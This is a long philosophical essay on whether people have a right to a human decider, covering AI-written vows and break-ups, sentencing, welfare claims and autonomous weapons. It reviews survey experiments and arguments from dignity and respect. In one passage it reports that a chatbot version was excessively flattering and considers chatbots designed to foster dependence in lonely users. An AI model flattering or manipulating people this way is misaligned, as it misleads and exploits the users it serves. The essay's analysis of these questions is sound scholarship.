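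Battisti (2025) tries to explain this kind of complaint in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*. In his example, Jamie argues with Kia, pastes her messages into ChatGPT, reviews its replies and sends them to her. The replies match what Jamie means and are better than anything Jamie could have written. Kia is persuaded and they make up.

Battisti considers three explanations of what Jamie did wrong and finds each incomplete. Jamie may have hidden the use of ChatGPT, but Kia could still be unhappy if Jamie had told her. Jamie may have been lazy, but nobody blames people who apologise well with little effort. Using ChatGPT may show a lack of commitment, but it may show the opposite if Jamie is insecure about writing and wants to get the apology right.

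Battisti's own explanation is that partners owe each other some things that others can provide and some that they must provide themselves. A man who has agreed to mow the lawn can pay a gardener to do it, because his partner wants a mown lawn. If her sister has died, he cannot pay a psychologist to comfort her instead, however good the psychologist is, because she wants comfort from him. Battisti treats apologies like comforting. Jamie has to do the thinking and feeling that produce the apology, and it has to be recognisable as coming from the person Kia knows.

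Vows seem to belong in the same group, but plenty of couples marry using words from a prayer book, which neither of them wrote, and nobody is wronged. In those weddings, the husband owes it to his wife to mean what he says. Battisti could reply that couples who agree to write their own vows expect more of each other, and he does say that such obligations depend on the partners' reasonable expectations. But a couple who both dread making speeches might happily agree to let a chatbot write the vows.

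If the wife did expect her husband to write the vows himself, though, and he owed her that, then on the usual view of duties and rights he violated a right of hers. But that right was to her husband's own words, not to a human author. She would have much the same complaint if his brother or a speechwriter he found online had written the vows. Battisti accepts that a friend who dictates an apology raises the same problem as ChatGPT, and thinks chatbots matter more mainly because they are cheaper and always available.

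Break-ups are closer to the decisions that courts and agencies make. On an earlier date, the journalist met a man who used AI to write difficult emails at his finance job, and wondered whether he would mind getting a break-up text written the same way. In that case the sender would have made the decision and delegated only the wording. But Pilar López-Cantero, a philosopher of love, says in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Ethics of Breakup Chatbots* that some people also ask chatbots whether to leave. She finds this worrying, though her evidence is anecdotal. If the man in the own-life case asks a chatbot whether to leave his girlfriend, and does so because the answer is yes, a machine has settled something very important to her.

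She has good reason to be hurt. But she had no right to have him stay, and he could have left for a silly reason or for none. He doesn't have to justify to her why he left, the way a court has to justify a sentence to the person it imprisons. So it is hard to see how she could have a right to have him decide by his own judgement.

He can behave this badly and still be within his rights. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981 that this is quite normal. In one of his examples, a lottery winner spends the money on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a deserving charity. He acts wrongly, but the money is his and others may not stop him. Waldron thought rights had to work this way. If they protected only choices that were morally right or indifferent, people would be free in trivial matters but not in important ones, where they can go badly wrong. Whom to marry and when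 to leave are important choices of this kind.

Waldron's argument explains why nobody may force the man to think harder before he leaves, but it doesn't show that his girlfriend has no claim against him. A guest who promised to come to dinner and stays at home violates his host's right, even though the host may not force him to come.

Nicolas Cornell, a law professor at the University of Michigan, offers a way to describe her position. His 2025 book argues that one person can wrong another without violating any of their rights. Molina writes in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell* that many eminent judges and philosophers, including Darwall, hold the opposite view. Cornell had already challenged that view in an article about Palsgraf, a 1928 New York case discussed on Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work. Railway employees helping a man onto a train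 knocked a package of fireworks out of his hands, and the explosion brought down some scales on a woman further along the platform. The court held that she could not recover damages because the railway had breached no duty to her. A dissenting judge thought it was enough that an employee had done something wrong and she had suffered from it.

Jotwell lists two of Cornell's marks of a right as the holder's ability to waive the other person's duty and to demand certain conduct. The wife has some of this power, since she could have told her husband beforehand that she didn't mind a chatbot, or insisted that he write the vows himself. The girlfriend has less, because she can ask her boyfriend to think for himself before he leaves but can't insist on it if he says no. On Cornell's view, she can still say that he wronged her by treating two years together as a question for a chatbot.

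His opponents would say that if the man wronged her, she must have had a right, perhaps to be treated with some consideration. They may be correct, but a man can also violate that right with a two-word text he typed himself, so it would not be a right to a human decision.

### What would change the verdict

The man who lets a chatbot run his personal life has no complaint, because he chose to use it. He would have one if his employer made him follow an AI life coach to keep his job. Van der Rijt and colleagues point out that pressure can make silly behaviour humiliating. Someone who thanks a toaster is only being playful, but a company policy requiring staff to ask the cafeteria fridge nicely to keep the food fresh would degrade them. The wrong is the compulsion, so an employer who made a man obey a human coach about his love life would also violate his rights.

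Manipulation also weakens the defence that he chose it. OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o, the version the journalist missed, had been "excessively flattering or agreeable". The company may not have intended this. But if a company deliberately designed a chatbot to make lonely people depend on it, their agreement to follow its advice would count for much less. The chatbot has no duties, so their complaint would be against its designers, for manipulating them. They could make the same complaint against a human guru who manipulated them.

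Deception can turn the vows case into a clear violation of the wife's rights. If the husband says he sat up all night writing the vows, he has lied to her. It would be worse if he had courted her for a year with messages a chatbot wrote, because she would have agreed to marry him partly on false evidence of what he was like. Telling her the truth in time would remove the deception, though she might still be disappointed.

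A promise has a similar effect. If he promised to write the vows himself, she has a right to have him do so. The couple could even promise each other not to use AI, while allowing help from friends, and she would then have a right against the use of a machine. But that right would come entirely from the promise, so it wouldn't be evidence of what people owe each other without one.

Children and other dependants are the hardest case. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether her ten-year-old son should change schools and follows its answer without further thought. She can't defend herself as the journalist could, because the boy didn't choose this. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that people who can't yet fully govern their own lives have a right to take part in governing them, so she should at least have asked him what he wanted. She probably also owed him some thought of her own, and she would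 have failed him just as badly by following a horoscope or a neighbour's advice. It is less clear that she would wrong him if she listened to him, checked that the program was better than she was at choosing schools, and then let it decide. The burglar and the welfare claimant are in the boy's position, because someone else has handed over a decision about them.

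## Do people prefer human deciders, and could that preference ground a right?

Most people in the position of the burglar or the welfare claimant would probably not choose a machine to decide their case. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans found automated risk assessments of people up for parole unacceptable and 42% found them acceptable. If so many people want a human to decide, perhaps courts and agencies owe them a human decision. Whether they do depends partly on what people object to and how firmly, which researchers have studied in experiments.

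### The early experiments

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, published nine studies in 2018, using paid online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read a short story in which either a person or a machine made a decision affecting someone's life or freedom. The participant then rated how acceptable it was for that decider to make it, on a scale from 1 to 5. These were some of the average ratings:

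| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike (good and bad outcomes combined) | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky operation, child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky operation, child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the parole comparison, the human decider was a committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, while the machine was CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies used for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making". The committee sounds much better suited to the job, which may explain some of the gap.

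Bigman and Gray's story in which the child recovers is a better test of this preference. A car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. Although the operation cures him, people thought it less acceptable for HealthComp to have made the decision than for Dr. Jones. Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. But when they gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, its ratings barely changed.

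Other changes to the story made a large difference. When 100 participants could choose who should decide about Jason, 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide with HealthComp's advice, 32 wanted Dr. Jones alone and only 4 wanted HealthComp alone. In another study, participants had to pick either the doctor or the machine. 7% picked the machine when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% picked it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%.

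This suggests that people seem to prefer good decisions and set that preference aside only when the two deciders are equally good. Yet when other participants rated a single decider, their ratings did not differ significantly between a success rate of 75% and one of 95%, even though the story gave the average doctor's rate as 75%. It is unclear which result shows what people really want.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave 1,710 Americans a story about a legal case and asked whether the procedure was fair. The study ran in September 2020. John Smith, aged 25, loses in every version of the story: he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, is denied bail on a drugs charge, or receives the maximum fifteen-year sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller has a fatal heart attack during his robbery. The decider was either a human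 or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. The researchers also varied whether John got a hearing and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. If the algorithm held a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on average than the human's. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.30, and reasoning that people could follow raised them by 0.31. The researchers repeated the bail version with 5,086 people in March 2021 and found a gap of 0.58, with similar benefits from hearings and clear reasoning. Those benefits were about as large for the algorithm as for the human judge, so an algorithm that heard John and reasoned clearly was rated about as fair as a human judge who did neither. The researchers take this as a sign that better procedures could close the gap, but people still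 rate a human judge who does both as fairer than an algorithm that does both.

People rated the algorithm lower than the human by about 0.56 points when John faced prison and 0.35 points when he wanted a refund, but the difference between those gaps could easily have been chance. The kind of case affected the ratings more than the kind of decider did. The algorithm that sentenced John to fifteen years received an estimated rating of about 4.4, while the human arbitrator who refused him a refund received only about 3.6.

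The researchers also tried to work out why people found the algorithm less fair. In the bail study, they attributed 29% of the gap in perceived fairness to a belief that the algorithm was less accurate and 27% to a belief that it was less thorough. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective explained 12%, and doubts about whether he felt able to put his arguments explained 2%. These estimates leave about 30% of the gap unexplained, and they rest on assumptions that the researchers admit they cannot verify. But if the estimates are roughly right, people prefer human judges in large part because they think human judges are more accurate and thorough.

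### Has the preference weakened?

The researchers collected all these answers before ChatGPT appeared. Many people have since used language models themselves, so attitudes could have changed.

The most substantial recent evidence comes from *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. People again found an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared when a human considered the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. According to NJB's announcement of a seminar on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the judge's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, and even minimal scrutiny closed the gap. The human's involvement fully reassured white and conservative participants, but only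 partly reassured Black liberals.

"Algorithm" could mean a language model or a much simpler formula, and research on language models specifically is more mixed. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review, reports that the public trusts judges who rely only on their own expertise more than judges who use AI. This seems to conflict with the 2026 experiments, although someone could trust a judge less for using AI and still find the procedure fair.

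*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) reports a survey about legal advice and mediation that asked people whether AI recommendations were trustworthy, fair and unbiased. The average answer was 2.92 out of 5, which is lukewarm rather than hostile. But people can ignore legal advice or leave mediation, while the burglar has no such choice about his sentence.

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged how socially appropriate various choices were in two economic games. Some read about a person making the choices, and others about a person who had delegated them to a language model. This design is more useful for studying the own-life case, where the man delegates his own choices, than for studying a court that delegates a decision about somebody else.

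People still seem to prefer human judges to fully automated ones, but most are satisfied if a human has the last word. The studies use different questions and scales, so we can't tell from them whether the preference has weakened since 2018.

For welfare decisions, whether people prefer a human decider depends heavily on how fast and accurate the alternative is. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) describes a study of 987 Americans, about a fifth of whom claimed welfare. Participants chose between public servants, who took eight weeks to decide a claim, and an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. People were more willing to use the program when it saved more time or made fewer mistakes. Claimants were less willing to use it than other participants, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. But the program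 was always less accurate, so a claimant could have favoured the public servants only because they made fewer mistakes.

### What the ratings leave open

None of these results shows that John Smith had a right to a human judge. Bigman and Gray came closest to asking about such a right, because one of their questions was whether the machine should be "forbidden" from making the decision. But people can want a practice forbidden without thinking it violates anyone's rights.

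Most participants also judged an imaginary case in which they had nothing at stake. The difference between welfare claimants and other people suggests that people unaffected by a decision can misjudge how those affected feel. What people accept probably also depends on what they are used to. Vos's observation that the British public tolerates automated pension decisions fits this, though it may only mean that few pensioners know how the decision is made.

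### Why the preference might still matter

Suppose the woman in the benefits case feels humiliated when she learns that no official looked at her file. This is worse than not getting what she wanted, because it hurts her and may stop her from claiming money she needs. Scanlon's point about the monument builder doesn't refute her complaint, because nearly everyone has good reason to want to avoid humiliation, whatever else they care about.

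Perceived unfairness is also a practical worry. In their 2022 article, Chen and colleagues call a procedure that citizens see as unfair "a harm in itself" and a threat to compliance. They rely on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. A government that saved money by replacing judges with programs might then have to spend some of it enforcing the programs' decisions.

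Humiliation is the stronger argument, but the experiments don't establish that it is widespread. The researchers asked about fairness and acceptability, and a person can rate a procedure half a point lower without feeling humiliated by it. Even real humiliation doesn't always give someone a claim. A man may feel humiliated when a woman sentences him, and half his town may feel the same way, but the court doesn't owe him a male judge, because nobody has demeaned him. The welfare claimant therefore has to show that the agency demeaned her by using a program, and her feelings alone aren't enough to establish that.

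The argument from compliance has the same weakness as the argument from public trust, since it is not about the burglar in particular. It also sets too low a standard. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a bad algorithmic process look legitimate. If only public acceptance mattered, a court could satisfy most people by having a judge glance at the program's sentence and sign it, even though the burglar would still have received an automated decision.

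### Shany's right to human contact

In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, Yuval Shany gives the preference more weight because he connects it with dignity. He argues that anyone who decides another person's fate stands above them in a hierarchy, so letting a machine decide may suggest, "at least in the eyes of some", that machines rank above people. A claimant who can opt out, or challenge the decision before a human, gets a process that reaffirms her standing.

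He thinks similar concerns could support a broader right to deal with human beings, even when nobody is making a decision. A patient might want a human nurse, a pupil a human tutor, and a customer a person at the call centre. Machines lack empathy, solidarity and humour, and some people find dealing with them dehumanising. He thinks the dispute over the German credit-scoring company Schufa, which reached the EU's Court of Justice, shows how hard it can be to separate a decision from other interactions with an algorithm.

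Shany also argues that existing duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI are a step toward a right to refuse. He suggests that knowing might seem meaningless if a person can do nothing about it. But the information can be useful even without a human replacement. A caller who knows she is talking to a chatbot can keep her medical history to herself, and a patient who knows a program read his scan can ask his doctor about its error rate.

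He says that "not every personal preference deserves to be recognized as a right", and excludes trivial interactions such as film recommendations. He also notes that many people may prefer AI, and that someone would still have to make a moral case for the new right. So he treats the preference as a sign that dignity may be at stake, which is more defensible than treating it as the ground of the right. But the sign is ambiguous, because much of the preference seems to come from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness. Those doubts are a reason to build better programs, and are not obviously about dignity.

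### If tastes changed

If the preference did ground the right, people who prefer machines would have no right to a human decision, so a court could let a program sentence them without asking them to waive anything.

A right grounded in people's preference for human deciders would also disappear as they got used to machines. If a welfare agency automated every decision for twenty years, until claimants no longer expected an official to read their files and stopped wanting one, the agency would have ended its duty to provide one just by neglecting that duty for long enough. But if workers have a right to privacy, an employer can't end it by reading their private letters until they stop minding.

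A defender might appeal instead to what claimants would want if they were well informed and had not given up hope. That is an improvement, but we would then have to ask what good reasons an informed claimant would have for wanting a human official, and those reasons, rather than the preference, would justify the right.

A better defence is that customs partly determine what counts as an insult. In some places, for example, it is rude to hand someone a business card with one hand. If everyone in a society took a machine's decision to mean that the person wasn't worth an official's time, an agency that knew this would insult claimants by having a machine decide their claims. The claimants could then have a real complaint, even though the same procedure would be harmless elsewhere. Shany allows for something like this when he says that human treatment may be close to the core of belonging to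 a society "at least at the present transitional phase".

But such a right would last only as long as the custom did, and the agency might be able to respect the right in other ways. It could explain that it uses the program for everyone, including business owners applying for grants, and that officials are available to help. If claimants then stopped taking the program as an insult, this ground would no longer require a human decision.

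### What preferences can do

People's preferences are still useful evidence of their interests. Welfare claimants know better than most what it is like to lose a payment by mistake. If they are particularly reluctant to let a program decide, the agency should find out why before it installs one. They may fear that the program cannot handle irregular earnings, which the agency should then test. Or they may want a chance to explain themselves, in which case a more accurate program would not be enough.

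Preferences also give the agency a reason to offer a choice. One claimant may want an automated decision in two weeks because she has no savings, while another would rather wait eight weeks for a public servant to decide. If the agency can afford both, it has little reason to impose either, and it doesn't have to settle whether anyone has a right to a human decision.

Letting people choose who decides is harder to defend in sentencing. If defendants could pick between a judge and a program, their lawyers would soon learn which was more lenient for burglary and which for fraud. Two burglars with the same record could then get different sentences because one had better advice. A court could reasonably refuse to offer that choice, even if defendants strongly wanted it.

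## Does respect for human dignity require a human decider?

In arguments about human decisions, dignity means the equal worth of all people, which others must acknowledge in how they treat them. Tamez and Symons observe in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that recent debates have tended to connect dignity with the intrinsic value of each person, an idea that underlies modern human rights. A burglar has as much dignity as a judge. He did nothing to earn it, and he doesn't lose it by breaking into a house. If his dignity gave him a right to a human judge, that right would rest on his status as a person, so better programs would not weaken it.

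The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a court treats a man as if he had no dignity when it leaves his sentence to a machine. She bases her argument on recognition respect, a term from a 1977 article by Stephen Darwall that means giving proper weight, in deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. Darwall contrasted it with appraisal respect, which *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* describes as judging people against some standard of excellence. Humphries (2021) points out that nobody can fail at being an agent in the way they can fail at a skill. Someone who makes a terrible decision about whether to go to the bar has still made a decision. A judge may therefore think very little of a burglar's character and still owe him a hearing before she sends him to prison.

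### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka's argument has four steps:

1. People owe each other recognition respect simply because they are human moral agents.
2. When a decision affects someone's most basic interests, especially life or liberty, this respect requires a moral agent to "bear the moral weight" of it.
3. A machine cannot bear that weight.
4. So if a machine makes the decision, the person does not get the respect that others owe them, even if the decision is correct.

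For Susienka, to bear the moral weight of a decision, someone has to understand what it means for this particular person's life, endorse it as right for that person and take responsibility for it. This is more than being the one to blame if something goes wrong. Philosophers who write about "responsibility gaps" mostly have errors in mind, such as a crash that nobody is clearly responsible for, but Susienka thinks something can be missing even when there was no error. In her cases it is also obvious whose job the decision was, because the judge had a duty to the defendant and passed it to a program.

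Susienka argues that a machine cannot take over this duty because it has no emotions or self-awareness and does not share the vulnerability that lets people feel compassion for each other. Whether a machine could ever be a moral agent is disputed. But she also asks whether it might still be wrong to hand the decision to a machine that could bear its weight, since the machine would lack the obligations that people have to one another. She doesn't defend an answer, but if she could establish that it would be wrong, her argument would hold however much machines improved.

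Susienka limits her argument to roles that already carry duties to particular people, such as the duties doctors have to patients, judges to defendants and citizens to each other. She mostly sets aside self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where people often have no time to take back control. She expects the protected decisions to concern liberty, health and relationships, but leaves the exact boundaries to public deliberation. Village, an Irish magazine, quotes a study participant who similarly distinguishes a £500 dispute over a second-hand car from sending somebody to prison.

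The limit to roles is less clear than it looks. In the benefits case, the official who would have read the woman's file has probably never met her. One of Susienka's own examples, a patient denied insurance coverage for life-saving treatment, has the same problem, since the insurer's clerk is not the patient's doctor. Susienka could say that a welfare official acts on behalf of citizens, who owe each other care. But then nearly every public decision would involve the required relationship, and only the stakes would limit the right.

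Arguments from status face the difficulty that a driver with a parking fine is as much a person as the burglar. Susienka can use the stakes to respond that the state owes both the same respect, but that a $40 fine has very little weight for anyone to bear.

### What outsourcing does to judges

Susienka also claims that outsourcing degrades the people who do it. A judge who sentences burglars herself regularly has a chance to ask whether the usual sentence is too harsh. If she only announces a program's results, she may stop asking and may become worse at judging. Susienka borrows Norman Spaulding's idea that, in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. One of her examples is a person who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery. She similarly worries that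 citizens may stop feeling responsible for their society if AI works out what they want from their data and then acts for them.

This could be a very good reason to keep human judges, but it doesn't give the burglar a right to one. If a judge has a duty to preserve her own moral abilities, she owes it to herself or to the public, not to him. Susienka has to rely on her argument about recognition respect to show that the court wrongs him.

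### The burglar's sentence

Suppose the program gives the burglar the right sentence, three years, and a clerk reads it out from a screen. His mother is ill and may die before his release. The program may have allowed for this, perhaps by taking two months off. On Susienka's view, the court has still wronged him, because nobody had to face the fact that they were separating him from his mother.

One reply is that the program treats every defendant alike, which is a way of treating them as equals. Susienka answers that a court can treat people the same without recognising any of them, and she is right. Parents who forget all their children's birthdays treat them equally but still neglect each one.

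However, part of what is disturbing about the scene is that a clerk reads the decision from a screen. Most people would be horrified to learn of a relative's death from an automated message, even though no machine had decided anything. Susienka wants a person both to make the decision and to communicate it, but a court could provide one without the other. A judge could explain the program's decision to the burglar in person and listen to his reaction. That would remove much of the coldness, although the decision would still be automated. Susienka insists that merely reporting a program's output fails to show respect. She may be right, but our discomfort with the clerk is weak evidence for her claim.

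The most doubtful step in Susienka's argument is the claim that respect requires someone to bear the moral weight. Darwall's definition doesn't establish it. A court gives weight to the fact that the burglar is a person when it provides him with a lawyer, hears his side and refuses to imprison him without good reason. It could do all this and still use the program. Susienka also requires somebody to be aware of what the court is doing to him and accept responsibility for it.

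Her demand is easier to accept in graver cases. If a state executed a man and no human had decided that he should die, many people would think it had disposed of him like an object, even if he was guilty and the law prescribed death. Three years in prison is much less serious than death but much more serious than a parking fine. Someone who accepts Susienka's view about the execution would need a reason to reject it for the burglar.

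Lefley makes a related legal argument in *AI in the Courtroom*, which asks whether the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights includes a right to a human judge. She argues that courts should read the article in light of human dignity, which includes protection from dehumanisation. An AI judge might dehumanise people by failing to hear them, or by depriving them of human judgment or empathy. She concludes that Article 6, read this way, strongly suggests keeping human judges at the core of the judicial process.

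Lefley is interpreting a legal human right, and a court could accept her reading without settling whether there is a moral right behind it. As a moral argument, her case is strongest on the failure to hear someone, which is dehumanising no matter who is responsible. It is weaker where she treats the absence of human judgment as dehumanising in itself. A sceptic about human judges would ask why it is, and Susienka's account of moral weight is one attempt to explain this.

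### Judging people by data about others

A different complaint is that a program deals with the burglar's data and not with him. Susienka says she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". She points out that programs draw conclusions from large amounts of data about other people. A program may judge someone by his postcode or by what his parents did.

She supports this with Nassim JafariNaimi's criticism of using the trolley problem to program self-driving cars. In one version of this thought experiment, someone can stop a runaway trolley by dropping a fat man into its path. The reader knows nothing about the man except that he is heavy enough to stop it. JafariNaimi asks how the example would sound if he were "my fat teenage brother".

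A program given only the burglar's age, postcode and criminal record has similarly little information about him. Such data can also introduce prejudice. According to Susienka, COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, used data that served as proxies for race. It wrongly rated Black people as high-risk more often than white people. The program's owner rejects many of the criticisms.

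But Susienka goes too far when she says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". If nine out of ten patients with a certain scan result have a tumour, a patient with that result has a good reason to agree to a biopsy. Judges also rely on generalisations. If a judge expects a man who has committed six burglaries to commit a seventh, she is reasoning from other burglars she has known.

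The burglar can reasonably object to a longer sentence for something he had no part in, such as where he grew up. He can also object if the decider ignores facts that set him apart, for example that he returned a stolen ring the next morning. Either a judge or a program could make these mistakes. Engineers can remove the postcode from a program's data, and a program that processes the whole file may take account of the ring when a hurried judge overlooks it. The complaint about data therefore supports a right to individual consideration, which is not necessarily a right to a human decision. Susienka would answer that a statistical program can only sort people into kinds, but human judges also do this routinely when they classify someone as a "first-time offender".

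### Weapons that choose their own targets

Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), makes a similar argument about weapons that select their own targets. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, people must treat their enemies as persons. Anything a soldier deliberately does to an enemy should express an attitude that the enemy can recognise as directed at him. For example, a soldier who considers whether a man might be a civilian before shooting him acknowledges his humanity. When a weapon chooses the target, nobody seems to have decided whether the man should live or die.

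Sparrow then raises a problem for this argument. If the weapon is not a moral agent, it may be better to regard it as a tool, like a rifle. The relationship that matters is then between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. She doesn't know who they will be, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates usually doesn't know either, and neither does a soldier who lays a mine.

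So Sparrow turns to the attitude that using such a weapon expresses. Mutilating a dead enemy is wrong, even though it causes him no suffering, because it shows contempt for his humanity. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill someone also shows contempt, and he cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to the idea. In a manuscript of *Robots and respect* he wrote that exposing people to death by robot is "to treat them like vermin", but the published article omits the phrase. Jenkins and Purves, in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), object that there is no real difference here between autonomous weapons and the ones armies already accept. If bombing people from a great height is compatible with respecting them, it is indeed hard to see why sending a robot would not be.

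The burglar has a better complaint than the enemy soldier in one way, because a court sentences a particular man, while a missile need not be meant for anyone in particular. The sentence also blames him for what he did, and it would be strange for blame to come from nobody. But Sparrow's point about tools applies to the burglar as well. If the officer who launches an autonomous weapon can count as the killer, perhaps the people who built or authorised the sentencing program can count as sentencing the burglar.

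### Could the designers show respect?

Like Huq, Susienka emphasises that people make choices when they build a program, including which errors to tolerate. For instance, a bank may set its program to reject some reliable borrowers so that it lends to fewer unreliable ones.

People could make such choices with great care. Imagine that engineers and legislators work on the sentencing program for two years. They interview former prisoners and their families, and they argue about how much a defendant's dying parent should affect the sentence. Then they vote to use the program, knowing that thousands of people will go to prison under it. They seem to show defendants a good deal of respect, perhaps more than some judges do.

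Susienka doesn't discuss whether this would be enough, but her account suggests that it wouldn't. She wants a human agent to endorse the judgment "for this person", aware of what it will mean for his life, and the legislators have never heard of the burglar. She also warns that a community can spread responsibility so widely that no one acknowledges having any.

But people can respect strangers through what they build. An architect who puts a ramp at the entrance to a library shows respect for wheelchair users she will never meet. Many of them would rather have the ramp than a porter who offers to carry them in, however attentive. Susienka could reply that a ramp doesn't decide anything about anybody. The distinction is fair, but she would then have to explain why decisions need personal attention when other important kinds of treatment don't. A law that fixed the same prison term for every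 burglary would also set sentences without personal attention, even with no machine involved.

### The indifferent judge

Now suppose the burglar does get a human judge. She has forty cases to finish in a six-hour day, or nine minutes for each. She barely looks up, imposes the usual three years and calls the next case.

Susienka's view implies that such a judge wrongs the burglar too, though she doesn't discuss this case directly. She writes that a life-changing decision about someone "ought not leave us cold". She is also doubtful about officials who approve what a program recommends, an arrangement that Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls "quasi-automation". She expects these officials to overrule the program rarely, because they face psychological and institutional pressure to conform. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the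 blame for a system they only partly control, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

So Susienka's argument supports a right to an attentive human. Even if attention is what matters, the burglar needs a human judge if only a human being can give the kind of attention she describes. Having a human judge is necessary but not enough, just as a fair trial requires a court although some courts are unfair. Susienka can add that people can improve, and she worries that turning to AI means giving up on that potential. If the government halved the judge's caseload, the judge might start to look up, whereas a program would have no more concern for the burglar however much time it had.

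This defence makes the right more expensive. If an attentive judge needs twenty-seven minutes for each case instead of nine, the court needs three times as many judges, and defendants will wait in jail while the government recruits them. The right would also be hard to enforce, because neither the burglar nor an appeal court can know what the judge felt. They can check whether she read the file, let him speak and gave reasons that fit his case, but a program might pass those tests too.

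Another problem is that most courts may not come close to Susienka's ideal. The UN Human Rights Committee warned in 2018 that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raised difficult legal and ethical questions. Yuval Shany, a member of the committee at the time, argues in *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?* (2024) that some objections to military AI rest on an idealised picture of human decision-making. He wants to compare machines with real people, who have biases and make mistakes.

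If the program replaces the nine-minute judge, the burglar loses much less than Susienka's argument implies. He loses the chance that, when he mentions his mother, the judge will stop and think about what she is doing. That chance could be worth having, but it is not the respect that Susienka says he deserves. He would have far more to complain about if the program replaced a judge who gave each defendant her full attention.

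### Does the insult depend on custom?

A complaint based on custom lasts only as long as the custom does. Sparrow's discussion of corpses suggests a way to limit this problem. He thinks the duty to respect the dead is deep and unlikely to change, although customs help determine what counts as mistreating a body. Similarly, a court might always owe the burglar respect, while his society's customs determine whether using a program is disrespectful. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than their critics might like, but he thinks it is still strong enough to justify a treaty banning them.

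These customs could differ between countries. In *The right to a human in the loop*, Jones (2017) studies the role dignity has played in data protection law on automated decisions and looks for the historical roots of disagreements between Europe and the United States. An American and a German defendant might reasonably interpret the same program differently.

Susienka doesn't say whether the insult depends on what people think of programs. Her main argument suggests that it doesn't, because someone nobody has considered goes unrecognised whatever other people think. But she also says that respecting dignity requires attention to the attitudes people communicate, and what an action communicates depends on how people understand it.

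She rejects the idea that popularity settles the matter. When more than half of Europeans in a 2021 poll supported replacing some legislators with AI, she thought people should ask how they came to trust each other so little. Yet she accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and she doesn't want to stop them from having one. This suggests that defendants could waive the right she defends.

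When a Black defendant chooses a program to escape a prejudiced judge, his choice shows that he expects worse treatment from the judge, but not that the program gives him all the respect he deserves. Sparrow discusses a somewhat similar case in his manuscript. Some people defend drones by saying that civilians in war zones prefer them to ground troops, who do more damage. Sparrow replies that this consent is in many ways coerced, because the alternative is a greater risk of being killed by soldiers.

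Still, automation does not always express contempt. A country whose judges are notorious for taking bribes might introduce a sentencing program to show that poor defendants count for as much as rich ones. If everyone understood it that way, a poor burglar could hardly say that the government had insulted him by using it. He could complain only that the program gave him three years in prison without anyone first understanding what they would mean for him. That complaint doesn't depend on custom, but it needs an argument that the decider has to understand what a sentence would mean for the defendant, and not merely take it into account.

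## Must the decider understand moral reasons and answer for the decision?

Suppose the sentencing program is right that the burglar deserves three years. He could still complain that the program did not understand why he deserves them, that nobody has told him why, or that nobody will answer for the sentence. These are separate complaints, though people often conflate them. A jury may convict him for good reasons and never disclose them. A press officer can explain a decision she had no part in, and a minister can take the blame for the mistake of a clerk he has never met. So a defender of human judges has to say whether the court owes the burglar a decider who acts for moral reasons, an explanation, or someone who is answerable for the sentence. Someone is answerable for a decision if others can demand that they justify it, and they are able to justify it and take the blame for it.

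### Acting for the right reasons

The claim that a decider must act for moral reasons comes mainly from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for an objection to these weapons that technical progress could not answer. According to the blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they found existing objections too contingent because they focused on flaws that better technology might fix. So they imagined a weapon that chooses its targets as well as a good soldier does, and asked whether anything would still be wrong with using it.

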